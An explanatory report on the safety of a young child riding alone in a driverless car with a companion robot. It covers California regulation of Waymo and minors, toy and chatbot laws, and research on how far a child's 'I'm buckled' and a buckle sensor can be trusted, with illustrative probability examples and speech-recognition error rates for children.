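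Safe Kids' later alliance of carmakers, researchers and safety advocates took a firmer position than the consortium. It wants state laws to bar children under 14 from riding in automated vehicles without adult supervision, and to stop anyone under 16 from being the only supervisor of younger children. It also wants legislators to say who is responsible for restraint and supervision, whether that person is on board or remote. The alliance gives no study to justify 14 over 13 or 15, so that age is best read as expert judgment. The call to name a responsible person is stronger, because it would make clear who is responsible whatever the child's age.

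### California's dispute over children in driverless taxis

How California's driverless taxi rules apply to children can depend on whether they restrict chartering a ride or travelling in one. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers, ruled in 2020 that a driverless service must be "available only to be chartered by adults 18 years and older". Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes the decision more bluntly: "No one under 18 may travel" unaccompanied.

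In March 2026, unions representing ride-hailing drivers filed a complaint accusing Waymo of breaking this rule by knowingly carrying unaccompanied minors. SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo* gives the filing date as March 17, but the commission's docket lists March 27. Farrell (2026) reported in *Complaint filed against Waymo for illegally transporting minors* that the unions wanted the commission to investigate whether Waymo had tried safeguards such as age verification, and to suspend its permit until it proved it was complying.

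Waymo admits that unaccompanied minors have used its cars but denies that this was illegal. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) sets out Waymo's argument that the rule stops minors from chartering a car but not from riding in one. If that is right, a parent could book a car and send a child alone in it. The word "chartered" supports Waymo, but the blunter sentence does not. Waymo also tells customers not to let minors ride without an adult or a teen account, which counts against its argument.

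Waymo also argues that the unions have "unclean hands" because drivers they represent have carried unaccompanied minors against the commission's rules too. That may affect the unions' right to complain, but it does not affect whether a child is safe in the car.

The parties' last briefs are due on December 23, 2026. If the schedule holds, the decision should follow within 60 days, by late February 2027. The commission will consider whether carrying unaccompanied minors raises safety issues and whether this case is the right place to deal with them. The financial remedies it describes are refunds to customers and fines that go to the state, so a family seeking damages for an injured child would have to go to court.

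Older plans in the unions' evidence show how ride-hailing companies handled the job of noticing a child. In 2016, Uber's California subsidiary relied largely on drivers, who could ask a young-looking rider's age and cancel the trip. In its plan, included in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), the subsidiary objected that checking riders' identification would be intrusive and would shut out people without it. Under the plan, a driver who arrived to find a child alone in a dangerous place at night might also reasonably decide to complete the trip and report it afterwards.

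A driverless taxi has nobody on board to make that decision, so Waymo has begun asking some riders to confirm their age mid-trip. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* describes adults who were amused to be asked and only briefly embarrassed by the false alarm. It is harder to know what to do when the rider is a child, because putting a child out on the sidewalk could be more dangerous than finishing the ride.

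In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo about minors riding alone while reviewing its passenger safety plan. Waymo described its age requirements for accounts, how it detects minors in the car and intervenes, its penalties for customers who break the rules, and its procedures for when it finds a child riding alone. On August 14, staff approved the plan and let Waymo expand in Northern and Southern California. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the plan complete and Waymo's answers responsive. Staff were checking that the plan covered the required subjects, and their letter gives no figures on how many children ride alone despite the rules. But a company that has told its regulator how it detects children will find it hard to argue later that it wasn't responsible for noticing them.

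The commission is considering whether to change the rule in a separate proceeding, R.25-08-013, which it opened in August 2025. In April 2026 it added the question of what extra qualifications, reporting and safety protocols a driverless service should need before carrying an unaccompanied minor. San Francisco's county transportation authority had already urged the commission to keep the prohibition, according to Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*.

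The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed on September 4, covers permits, airports and other administrative matters. It would leave the rule on unaccompanied minors unchanged and defer that issue to a later decision. It could take effect only after a vote, on October 8 at the earliest.

These rules would not protect Mia whatever the commission decides, because they apply to companies that carry people for money, and her family owns its car.

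### Waymo's teen accounts

Outside California, Waymo carries minors as part of its business. It launched teen accounts in Phoenix in July 2025, which a parent must link to their own account. According to Waymo (2025), specially trained support agents can help during the ride and bring a parent into the conversation.

Nashville followed in September 2026, with a minimum age of 13 and a service area of 50 square miles, compared with 14 and 315 square miles at the Phoenix launch. Williams reported in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17* that these were the only two markets at the time. Waymo has since added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and now accepts 13-year-olds in all eight markets, a year younger than Safe Kids' alliance would allow. Children under 13 can ride only with an adult, so Mia would have to wait six years to ride without one.

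The accounts are a clear example of an undertaking. Waymo offers parents "peace of mind" and cites its trained agents as part of the reason, which invites parents to rely on them. If an agent ignored a frightened 13-year-old's call for help, Waymo would have difficulty arguing that it had agreed only to drive the car. But the undertaking has limits. An agent who can help when a teenager calls may not be watching for a seat belt that comes undone. Waymo's rider rules also make customers responsible for restraints, requiring them to bring and install a car seat or booster for any child under eight.

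### Laws on talking toys and companion chatbots

Laws written for companion machines mostly protect children from what the machine says to them. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, and would probably cover Mia's robot. The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user to take breaks. Someone injured by a violation can sue.

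The crisis rule already gives companion chatbots a small monitoring role by requiring them to recognize signs of danger in ordinary conversation and respond. New York has required something similar of AI companions since November 2025. Neither law requires a robot to infer from a remark about a teddy bear that a child isn't wearing a seat belt. The coming halts on sales of companion toys in both states don't require this either, and they don't apply to robots that families already own.

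US federal toy law focuses on physical dangers. Toys for children aged 12 and under must meet a mandatory standard on hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and batteries, and an outside laboratory must test them. Tests for small parts do not check what a toy says, so the panda that told testers where to find knives could pass them all. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

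The European Union is moving toward a broader duty. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. A new Toy Safety Regulation came into force on January 1, 2026, and will require makers of connected toys to consider risks to children's mental as well as physical health. Most of the regulation applies only from August 1, 2030.

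### When the company disappears

A company can carry out these duties only while it stays in business. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a companion robot designed to teach children social and emotional skills, ran out of money and announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie depended on the company's servers and would stop working without them. Some parents posted videos of their children sobbing when they learned this.

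Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute film made from four of these videos, then asked them in open-ended questions who was responsible. The participants blamed the company most often, for its finances and for designing a robot that could not work without it. They also held the developers, marketers, government and parents partly responsible, and expected parents to limit the child's time with the robot and explain that it was not alive.

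Democrats tended to blame the company and look to legislation, while Republicans put more weight on parents and the market. Parents talked about how to help a child through the loss, and people without children were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot. People were split almost evenly on whether such a service should have to continue after a shutdown, and many were unsure.

The participants had just watched children cry when the researchers asked them who was responsible for it, so they were unlikely to answer "nobody." They did not have to own a Moxie. Dividing the 72 participants by politics left only about two dozen in each group, so the party differences are suggestive at best. The study is more useful as a list of what people expect than as a measure of how many expect it.

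Moxie's shutdown ended a companionship. If Mia's robot shut down, she would also lose a belt check, and the law on undertakings gives more guidance on that loss. Someone who takes on a protective job can usually give it up, but must take care not to leave the other person worse off than if the job had never been started. The Coast Guard could have closed its lighthouse as long as it told the sailors. Similarly, the maker could stop checking belts, but it would have to make sure Mia's mother knew before she next sent her daughter off alone.

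The participants' most common technical suggestion was that a robot should keep its basic functions without the company's servers. This would suit a monitor even better than a companion. A buckle sensor and a spoken reminder can work without an internet connection, although a call to Mia's mother can't. Yang and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require insurance, money held in escrow or a documented transition plan before such a robot goes on sale. Insurance would matter most if a child had been hurt, because a bankrupt company may owe her compensation that it can't pay.

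## What a child's word is worth: "I'm buckled" as evidence

When Mia's robot asks about her belt and she answers "Yeah, I did it," the robot has to decide how much weight to give her answer. We'll assume for now that it heard and understood her correctly. Nearly every child who is wearing a belt will say yes, so the weight depends mainly on how often children who aren't wearing one say yes too. Mia's answer would settle the matter if they almost never did, but it would be less informative the more often they did, and useless if they always did.

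Researchers don't appear to have measured that second number in cars. The closest evidence comes from laboratory studies of how children, mostly younger than Mia, answer yes-no questions, and from surveys of how children actually ride.

### Why an unbelted child might say yes

A yes bias is a tendency to answer yes regardless of the facts. Psychologists measure it by showing a child an object and asking questions about it, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. With a blue cup that isn't glass, for instance, they ask "Is this blue?" and "Is this made of glass?" A child who always says yes gets the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong.

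The bias towards answering "yes" is strongest in toddlers. In *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, Fritzley and Lee (2003) found it consistently in two-year-olds, while three-year-olds gave mixed results. Four- and five-year-olds had no bias when they could understand the question, and leaned towards "no" when they couldn't.

A robot might put less pressure on a child than an adult does. Okanda, Kanda and colleagues tested this in *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013). They asked 115 Japanese children 24 questions each about familiar objects, such as an apple, and unfamiliar ones, such as a shoehorn. Some children faced a woman they didn't know, some watched her on video, and some watched a robot on video. The three-year-olds were biased towards answering yes in nearly every condition, including with the robot. The four-year-olds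 showed this bias only when the woman was in the room. With the robot, they showed no bias about familiar objects and a bias towards answering no about unfamiliar ones.

Okanda and colleagues think three-year-olds say yes on impulse. Three-year-olds answer faster than six-year-olds, and the bias toward saying yes is associated with weaker language skills and self-control. The researchers think older children can hold back a "yes" but may still give one to an adult who seems to expect it.

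*Children's yes bias and preferences toward others* (Okanda, 2023) describes later experiments in which Nao, a small humanoid robot, questioned children aged 3 to 5 face to face. The children answered it much as they answered people, so Mia's robot may not get franker answers than a person would.

"Did you buckle up?" also differs from "Is this blue?" because it asks about something the child did. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes–no questions concerning actions* reports that earlier studies of such questions disagree about which way children lean. One found that children aged 3 to 5 leaned towards yes in simulated forensic interviews, a similar one found that children aged 2 to 5 leaned towards no, and a third found no clear bias between 3 and 7. Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing preschoolers*, note that children leaned towards no when researchers asked about a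 traumatic injury, particularly when there was some uncertainty. At seven, Mia has probably outgrown the automatic yes, but she is old enough to have reasons for saying yes when it isn't true.

One reason is that children want to please. In another of Okanda's experiments, the robot asked children questions about itself, such as "Is Nao clever?" and "Is Nao clumsy?", and adults asked similar questions about themselves. Children of every age tended to say yes to the compliments. The older ones tended to say no to the insults, whether a robot or a person was asking. Okanda takes this as a sign that older children adjust their answers to spare feelings, including a robot's. These questions have no correct answer, so the children may also have thought that Nao was clever. But when a cheerful robot asks "Are you all buckled up?", a child can easily tell that "yes" is the welcome answer.

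Children of Mia's age seem to treat a robot interviewer much like a human one. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, an adult and a humanoid robot called KASPAR each interviewed the same 21 children, aged 7 to 9, about a special event at their school. The children behaved similarly with both, although there were differences in how long the interviews lasted, where the children looked and how quickly they replied. However, a school event is an easy subject, and none of the children had broken a rule.

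Children who have broken a rule often lie about it. In Talwar and Lee's *Development of Lying to Conceal a Transgression* (2002), researchers left children aged 3 to 7 alone with a toy and told them not to peek. Most peeked. When asked, about half of the three-year-olds who had peeked confessed, while most of the older children who had peeked denied it. So when a robot asks whether a child is buckled, a seven-year-old is less likely than a three-year-old to say yes without thinking, but better able to lie deliberately. If Mia has climbed out of her belt and knows that the robot will call her mother, she has a good reason to lie.

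Mia may also be wrong without lying. To her, "buckled" may mean only that the belt clicked, but the robot needs to know whether the lap belt lies low across her hips, whether the shoulder strap crosses her chest, and whether she is on her booster.

### How often children unbuckle or ride in the wrong restraint

In a Yale survey of 378 parents, just over half said that at least one of their children had unbuckled themselves in a car seat (HealthDay, *More than half of kids in car seats have unbuckled themselves*, 2011). Of the children who unbuckled, 43 percent did it while the car was moving (Medical Xpress, 2011).

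A newer British figure is much lower. Fox reports in *Does your child escape from their car seat?* that the consumer group Which? surveyed 1,883 parents with a child under five in 2022, and 12 percent of the children had escaped from their seats. The Yale figure is higher partly because it counts parents rather than children, and a parent with several children is more likely to have seen at least one escape.

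Both surveys are mainly about small children. Three quarters of the children who unbuckled in the Yale survey were three or younger, and the oldest was six and a half. But the researchers had asked when a child first unbuckled, so the ages don't show when children stop doing it. Mia can certainly work a buckle. Parents in the Yale survey usually responded by pulling over, telling the child off and buckling them in again, and nobody in Mia's car can do that. In Waymo's *Child Safety Advocates Point to Need for Conversation, Awareness*, Torine Creppy, the president of Safe Kids, listed children who unbuckle themselves or each other among the situations that driverless cars will have to deal with.

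A child can also be buckled but not properly restrained. For *The 2023 National Survey of the Use of Booster Seats* (Werth, 2025), observers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, looked at 7,746 children in cars stopped at places such as gas stations and day care centers. Among those aged 4 to 7, 69.1 percent were in a suitable forward-facing seat or booster, 17.2 percent wore only a seat belt, and 13.2 percent counted as unrestrained.

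Most children in the seat-belt-only group could have truthfully said "I'm buckled." But without a booster, up to 75 percent of children aged 6 to 12 are unlikely to get a good lap-belt fit in most cars, according to *Situational Use of Child Restraint Systems and Carpooling Behaviors*. Some "unrestrained" children could have said it too, because Werth counts a child as unrestrained if the shoulder strap is behind the shoulder. Even a child on a booster may have the strap in the wrong place, the most common booster mistake in the research that NHTSA's *Child Passenger Safety State of Knowledge* (2026) reviewed.

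Adults often get restraints wrong too, so it would be unfair to expect a seven-year-old to know. Technicians who checked car seats across the United States in 2024 found that 67.1 percent were incorrectly installed and used, according to AAA's *Child Passenger Safety Week 2025* (2025). *Child restraint misuse* (Schwebel, MacKay and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,477 drivers at seven US sites and found that only 11.9 percent of the seats were right in every detail. But the average seat passed about 85 percent of the checklist items, and Schwebel and colleagues stress that these children were much safer than they would have been unrestrained. The study left out boosters, which Mia needs.

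A slightly twisted strap and an unused belt are therefore very different problems, and only the second is an emergency. In a study of 39,993 children aged 1 to 13 in US trauma center records of car crashes, 39 percent had used no restraint (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 2026). Another 19 percent had the wrong type for their age or size, a problem that affected 39 percent of seven-year-olds. These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary rides, because unrestrained children are more likely to be hurt badly enough to appear in the records. The same caution applies to deaths. NHTSA reports that among the 585 children killed in US passenger vehicles in 2024 whose restraint use was known, 229 were unrestrained.

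### What a buckle sensor detects

Embarrassment and the wish to please don't affect a buckle sensor, but it detects only whether the belt is latched. Mia's mother wants to know whether the belt is holding Mia in place, and Mia could sit on top of the fastened belt or put it behind her back without changing the reading.

Carmakers can build systems that detect more. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now gives points for detecting three kinds of misuse: a fastened buckle with no belt across the body, a belt that runs entirely behind the back, and a lap belt worn with the diagonal strap behind the back. But its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) applies these tests only to the driver's seat for now, so a car could earn full marks without detecting that a child in the back is sitting on her belt. Euro NCAP may add other seats in 2029.

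The sensor is even less informative for younger children. A four-year-old may sit in a child seat with its own harness, while the car's belt only holds the seat in place. NHTSA (2025) explained in its rule on belt warnings that such a seat registers as a buckled passenger. It would register the same way if the harness were open. Other child seats attach to metal anchors in the car and don't need the belt, which can set off false alarms. NHTSA's remedy is to fasten the unused belt behind the child seat, according to Safe Ride News' *Rule upgrade requires a rear seat belt warning system* (2025). This stops the alarm because the sensor then reads "latched", even though the belt isn't holding anyone.

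Sensors in the seat cushion could show whether anybody is sitting there, but only about 7 percent of 2022 model-year vehicles in the United States had them in the back. The sensors also have trouble detecting children. IEE, a sensor maker, told NHTSA that it knew of no car on the market that could meet the agency's proposed test for detecting a six-year-old. It added that a booster presses on the cushion differently from a person, so the system may treat the seat as empty. IEE was arguing against a stricter test and had a reason to stress the difficulty, but a carmakers' association made much the same point.

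American law won't require anything better soon. From September 2028, new cars will need a warning that shows the driver which rear belts are fastened or unfastened, and carmakers can meet that requirement with buckle sensors alone. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), NHTSA worried that a system might miss a small child and show the seat as empty, and that the driver would then assume the child was belted. The warning also has to be visible from the driver's seat, which doesn't help Mia. The agency plans a separate rule on warnings in driverless vehicles.

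The robot can learn more by checking the sensor's history. Suppose the belt came undone for ten seconds and latched again shortly before Mia said, "Teddy's got the belt now." That would fit with her getting out and buckling the bear in her place. If the belt had stayed latched, it would be more likely that she had tucked him in beside her, although a small child can also wriggle out from under a fastened strap.

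### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They show how to combine a child's answer with a sensor reading, and nobody has measured most of them.

Suppose children like Mia take 1,000 rides and wear their belts properly on 900 of them. When asked if they're buckled, they say yes on 98 percent of the rides when they are properly belted and 70 percent of the rides when they aren't. Otherwise they say no. The buckle sensor reads "latched" on 99 percent of the properly belted rides and 5 percent of the others.

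Children say yes on 882 of the 900 rides when they are belted (98 percent) and on 70 of the 100 rides when they aren't (70 percent). Of the 952 rides with a "yes", the child is belted on 882, or 92.6 percent. The answer therefore raises the probability that the child is belted only from 90 percent to 92.6 percent.

A "no" makes much more difference. It raises the chance that the child is unbelted from 10 percent to 62.5 percent, because 30 unbelted children say it and only 18 belted ones do. The table gives the same calculation for the sensor and for the two sources together.

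| What the robot knows | Rides with the belt worn | Rides without | Chance the child is unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Child says yes | 882 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Child says no | 18 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Sensor reads latched | 891 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Latched, but child says no | 17.8 | 1.5 | 7.8% |
| Sensor reads unlatched | 9 | 95 | 91.3% |
| Unlatched, but child says yes | 8.8 | 66.5 | 88.3% |

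When the buckle sensor reads latched, the robot estimates a 0.6 percent chance that the child is unbelted. If she then says she isn't buckled, that chance rises to about 8 percent, slightly higher than for a child who says she is buckled in a car with no sensor.

The 90 percent starting figure is reasonable. Werth found that 88.2 percent of children under 13 were restrained, and *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) found that 91.3 percent of adults in the front passenger seat wore belts. NHTSA used a higher figure, 98 percent, for children aged 6 to 10 in its belt-warning rule. But 90 percent may be too high for Mia. The booster seat survey included an interview with an adult in the car, and Mia has no adult with her. Her ride is also short, and the studies NHTSA reviewed found that children were more likely to go unrestrained on short trips.

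The sensor's 5 percent error rate depends heavily on what "not worn properly" means. That rate is plausible if most unbelted children leave the buckle undone. But if half of them have latched the belt behind their backs or around a toy, the sensor will read "latched" on 50 of the 100 unbelted rides instead of five. A latched reading then means only a 94.7 percent chance that the child is wearing the belt properly, and if the child admits to not wearing it properly after that reading, the chance of danger is 46 percent.

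The calculation also assumes that the child and the sensor err independently, so an unbelted child is just as likely to admit it when the sensor has missed the problem as when it hasn't. In fact, she may be less likely to admit it, or more. A child who latched the belt behind her to stop the warning chime is hiding something, and might admit it only 10 percent of the time. An admission after a latched reading would then mean a 3 percent chance of danger. A child who gave her belt to a bear may be proud of it and tell the robot 60 percent of the time, which would raise the chance of danger to 14 percent.

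A child's answer and the sensor reading are least independent when the child doesn't know how to wear the belt. If Mia thinks the strap goes behind her, she will latch it there and honestly say she's buckled. The sensor will also show a latched belt, so the same mistake will make both pieces of evidence misleading.

### Why an assurance should not cancel a check

The example supports a rule that the robot may become more concerned when a child admits to a problem, but must not cancel a check because the child says everything is fine. A check means any way of finding out that doesn't depend on the child's word, such as reading the sensor or looking at the strap.

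The rule follows from how much each answer changes the odds. A belted child is only 1.4 times as likely as an unbelted one to say yes (98 percent against 70), while an unbelted child is 15 times as likely as a belted one to say no (30 percent against 2). If a 10 percent chance of danger was enough to justify a check, the 7.4 percent that remains after a "yes" will almost always be enough too. How much danger justifies which response is a separate question.

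A child's "yes" could replace checking the belt only if unbelted children were far more honest. Suppose the robot starts out 90 percent sure that a child is buckled and needs to be 99 percent sure. A "yes" is enough only if unbelted children say it no more than about 9 percent of the time. The peeking experiment gives little reason to expect that of seven-year-olds who fear getting into trouble.

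A child's assurance is most dangerous when it contradicts the sensor, because a robot that trusts the assurance would ignore its best evidence in favor of its worst. If the sensor reads "unlatched" and Mia insists she is buckled, the chance that she is unbelted falls only from 91 to 88 percent.

Asking again doesn't help much either. A child who lied the first time has the same reason to lie again, and an honest child may change a correct answer. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, preschoolers guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter then asked a neutral follow-up question. Children tended to switch when they thought the person asking knew the answer, presumably because they took the question as a hint that they were wrong. Mia is older than those children and knows more about her belt than they did about the sticker. But if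 she believes the robot can sense the buckle, "Are you sure?" could still make her doubt herself.

The robot might try to learn how far it can trust Mia in particular. It wouldn't learn much from fifty rides on which she was belted and said yes, because they show only what she says when she is belted. To learn what she says when she isn't, it would have to catch her without a belt several times, and those rides would themselves give her mother better reasons to stop sending her out alone.

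Admissions can be false too. Mia might be teasing, playing a game or hoping to get her mother on the phone, and younger children sometimes say no because they don't understand the question. If belted children said no on 10 percent of rides instead of 2, a child who said no would have only a 25 percent chance of being unbelted. That is still two and a half times the starting figure, and looking takes little effort. Under the rule, an admission therefore raises concern but doesn't count as proof.

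"Teddy's got the belt now" is weaker evidence than a plain "no" because it has innocent meanings. Its one advantage is that Mia said it without being asked, so she wasn't choosing between answers the robot had offered or trying to work out which one was expected.

The rule also applies if Mia says she has taken her belt off and then adds "Only joking!", because the second remark is another assurance. If the robot treated it as an ordinary "yes", the chance that she is unbelted would fall from 62.5 percent to about 54 percent. She may well have been joking, but the robot should still check.

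### The honest child

One objection is that checking insults children who tell the truth. In the example, 882 of the 952 children who say yes are right, so a robot that checks every "yes" will question nearly 13 honest children for each one who is unbelted. Mia did buckle up when told to, and a companion that answers "Let me make sure" may teach her that telling the truth makes no difference.

Part of the reply is that you can believe someone and still check. After Mia's "yes", the robot should think it very likely that she is belted, but it checks because the remaining risk is serious. Flight attendants look at every passenger's belt before takeoff, and few passengers feel accused of lying. They would feel differently if the attendant asked whether they were buckled, heard the answer and then bent down to look.

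So the robot should start with "Show me your belt," before Mia has made any claim for it to doubt. It can ask at the start of every ride, whatever she did last time, and thank her when she shows it. Asking this way also avoids telling her which answer is right.

*Cake or broccoli?* reports that young children tend to choose the last option they hear. If this bias extends to questions about seat belts, "Is your belt on or off?" will produce false alarms, and reversing the order will produce false assurances. People who interview child witnesses generally prefer open prompts such as "Tell me what happened," which make the child supply the details.

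Asking a child to show her belt gives better evidence than asking whether she is buckled, because a demonstration is harder to fake than a "yes". Suppose, again only for illustration, that 95 percent of belted children can show the robot a properly worn belt, and that 10 percent of unbelted children appear to. A successful demonstration then raises the robot's confidence that the child is belted from 90 to 98.8 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for a "yes". If she can't or won't show the belt, the chance that she is unbelted rises from 10 to 67 percent. An unbelted child might also put the belt on to show it, which solves the problem without anyone catching her in a lie.

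These benefits depend on the robot having a camera, and even then a booster seat or a thick coat may hide the lap part of the belt. Without a camera, the robot can ask the child, "Where does the strap go on you?" Her answer is still only her word, but "over my shoulder and my tummy" gives the robot more information than "yes", and a different answer could reveal that she thinks the strap belongs behind her. The robot shouldn't ask her to unclip the belt and click it in again to prove that it works, because she would be unbuckled in a moving car.

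A demonstration also shows only where the belt is at that moment. Mia could show it at the curb and give it to Teddy two minutes later. When she mentions him, the robot can ask to see both her belt and the bear's. That keeps the game going and gives an honest child no reason to take offense.

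## How a child's words get misread and what harm follows

Until now, Mia's robot has heard every word correctly and known what she meant. A real robot puts each remark through five stages, and "Teddy's got the belt now" could go wrong at any of them:

1. The microphone picks up the sound. If the robot is talking at the time, it may miss part of the sentence.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. "Belt" might come out as "bell".
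3. A language model interprets the text. Mia could be reporting a fact, playing a game or both.
4. The robot connects the meaning to the car: which belt, on which seat, and who is behind it.
5. The robot acts by checking the belt, calling Mia's mother or going on with the story.

Some newer models reply to sound without making a transcript, but they can make the same mistakes. Later stages tend to hide earlier errors. If the transcript reads "Teddy's got the bell now," a language model will write a sensible reply about a bell, and nobody reading the conversation afterwards will know that Mia mentioned a belt.

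### Hearing a seven-year-old

Some mistakes happen because the robot isn't listening when the child speaks. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio. According to the retailer Galaxus, Gabbo didn't listen while it was talking, and it cut children off when they paused for a second. On Mia's ride, a robot that stops listening at a pause could hear "I'm buckled... no, wait, I'm not" as "I'm buckled."

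Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100 percent because software can add words that nobody said.

Speech recognizers make many more errors with young children than with older ones. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) tested the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, without extra training on children's speech. Its word error rate was 43.9 percent for ages 4 to 7, 13.4 percent for ages 8 to 10 and 18.6 percent for ages 11 to 15. Another model had an error rate of 75.2 percent for the youngest group.

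Mia is at the top of that youngest group, so her rate would probably be lower. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) gives results by school grade. For every 100 words children said, Whisper replaced 31 to 35 with wrong words in kindergarten, about 21 or 22 in first grade, 16 to 18 in second grade and 10 or 11 in fourth. It also added 15 to 47 words per 100 in kindergarten, but only two or three in fourth grade.

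Adults' speech is easier to recognize than children's, though the gap depends on the recording. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports that one system had error rates of 12 percent for adults and 18 percent for children. In recordings from American homes, the rates were 30 to 37 percent for adults and 21 to 111 percent for children, and were highest for the youngest. Error rates were lower for some children than for the adults, perhaps because the children wore the cameras and were closest to the microphone. A microphone near Mia's seat might therefore help as much as better software.

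Newer recognizers are much more accurate. *KIRA* (2026) compared seven of them on MyST, a large collection of American children's conversations with a virtual science tutor. Without extra training on children's speech, their error rates ranged from 13.9 to 38.1 percent, with Whisper the worst. With that training, the lowest error rate was 8.8 percent.

Even that figure may overstate how well speech recognition would work for a belt check. The children in MyST were in grades 3 to 5, so most were older than Mia. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) explains that a common procedure for cleaning the data also discards anything shorter than three words, because it gives too little context to tell similar-sounding words apart. This removes answers like "I'm buckled" and "no," which a belt check depends on.

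Short answers are hard because the recognizer has to rely on the sounds alone, without the other words that usually make up for a missed sound in a long sentence. "On" and "off" begin with much the same vowel, and "can" and "can't" differ by one consonant. *PEDBench* (2026) tested how well four models identified individual speech sounds in children's speech. The best got 77.9 percent right, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash got 74.8 percent.

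Mia would also be chatting, which is harder to recognize than reading aloud. In *CHSER* (2025), the error rate for one collection of children's speech was 26.2 percent when they followed a script and 40.6 percent when they spoke freely. The researchers then used language models to correct the transcripts. On the scripted speech, a model trained on errors in adult speech raised the error rate to 30.4 percent, while one trained on errors in children's speech cut it to 13.3 percent. Such correction favors likely sentences, so it may change an unusual one, such as a sentence about a bear wearing a seat belt.

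None of these recordings was made in a moving car, so they don't establish Mia's error rate. In a car, the microphone also picks up tire noise, a fan and the robot's own voice, and it may be a meter from the child. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* names distance and background noise as significant remaining problems. The robot also has to answer right away, and *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) notes that live recognition is usually less accurate than processing a finished recording.

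The robot can also attribute someone else's words to the child. Suppose it asks Mia whether she is buckled, and her four-year-old brother Ben, who is riding with her, shouts "Yes!" The robot records it as her answer. *ChildVox* (2026) tested how well software works out who is speaking when. The best model had an error rate of 17.7 percent on one set of recordings involving children and 42.5 percent on another. In the Cambridge study, Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. That could happen even when Mia rides alone, if her mother is on speakerphone.

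### Why a lost "not" matters so much

Word error rate counts losing an "um" the same as losing the "not" in "I'm not buckled," even though the second mistake reverses the meaning. *SITAR* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a request to book a flight. Deleting one "not" gave a word error rate of 5.3 percent, whether it changed which flight the speaker wanted or only the reason for wanting it. A common automatic measure of similarity in meaning also scored both faulty transcripts above 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

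The invented figures from the last section's worked example show how this could affect a belt check. Suppose that on 1,000 rides, 952 children say "I'm buckled" and 48 say "I'm not buckled." The recognizer drops the "not" from 10 percent of the "I'm not buckled" answers and wrongly adds one to 2 percent of the "I'm buckled" answers. That makes about 24 mistakes in 2,048 words, a word error rate of 1.2 percent, which is far better than any result above.

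If the recognizer heard perfectly, "I'm not buckled" would mean a 62.5 percent chance that the child was unbelted. With this recognizer, the chance is only 46 percent. Most of the drop comes from the recognizer adding a "not" that the child didn't say. Children say they are buckled about 20 times as often as they say they aren't, so even rare errors of this kind produce as many misheard admissions from belted children as those children actually speak.

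The transcript drops the word "not" on only about five rides, and on three of them the child is unbelted. These errors raise the chance of danger after a transcript of "I'm buckled" only from 7.4 to 7.6 percent. But those three children told the truth about a danger, and the robot may have thanked them for buckling up. A robot that still checks after hearing "I'm buckled" can catch the mistake.

A maker could measure this directly. *Beyond WER* (2026), a paper on software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients, defines a negation error rate as the share of conversations in which the transcript gets at least one medically relevant "no" wrong, such as turning "no fever" into "fever". A similar error rate for "on", "off", "not" and "can't" would show more about how well a belt check works than the average error rate over all words.

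### Understanding what she meant

Even if the robot hears every word correctly, it still has to work out what Mia meant. When she says "Teddy's got the belt now," it might try to decide whether she is pretending and ignore the remark if she is. That would be a mistake, because children use real objects in pretend games. Mia may be pretending that Teddy is a passenger, but the belt around him is real and may be hers.

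Pronouns such as "it" cause misunderstandings because the robot may not see what Mia is talking about. "It's off" could refer to her belt, her cardigan or the tablet. "It's round my neck" could mean a scarf, or it could mean the shoulder strap, which can strangle a child. In that case the buckle sensor would read "latched" even though the belt was putting her in danger.

A robot can also misread a child's tense. "I was buckled" might be an honest child's protest at being asked again, or it might mean that she has since climbed out. If the robot keeps a short summary of the conversation, as many chatbots do, it could record either meaning as "Mia says she is buckled" and have no record of the difference for the rest of the ride.

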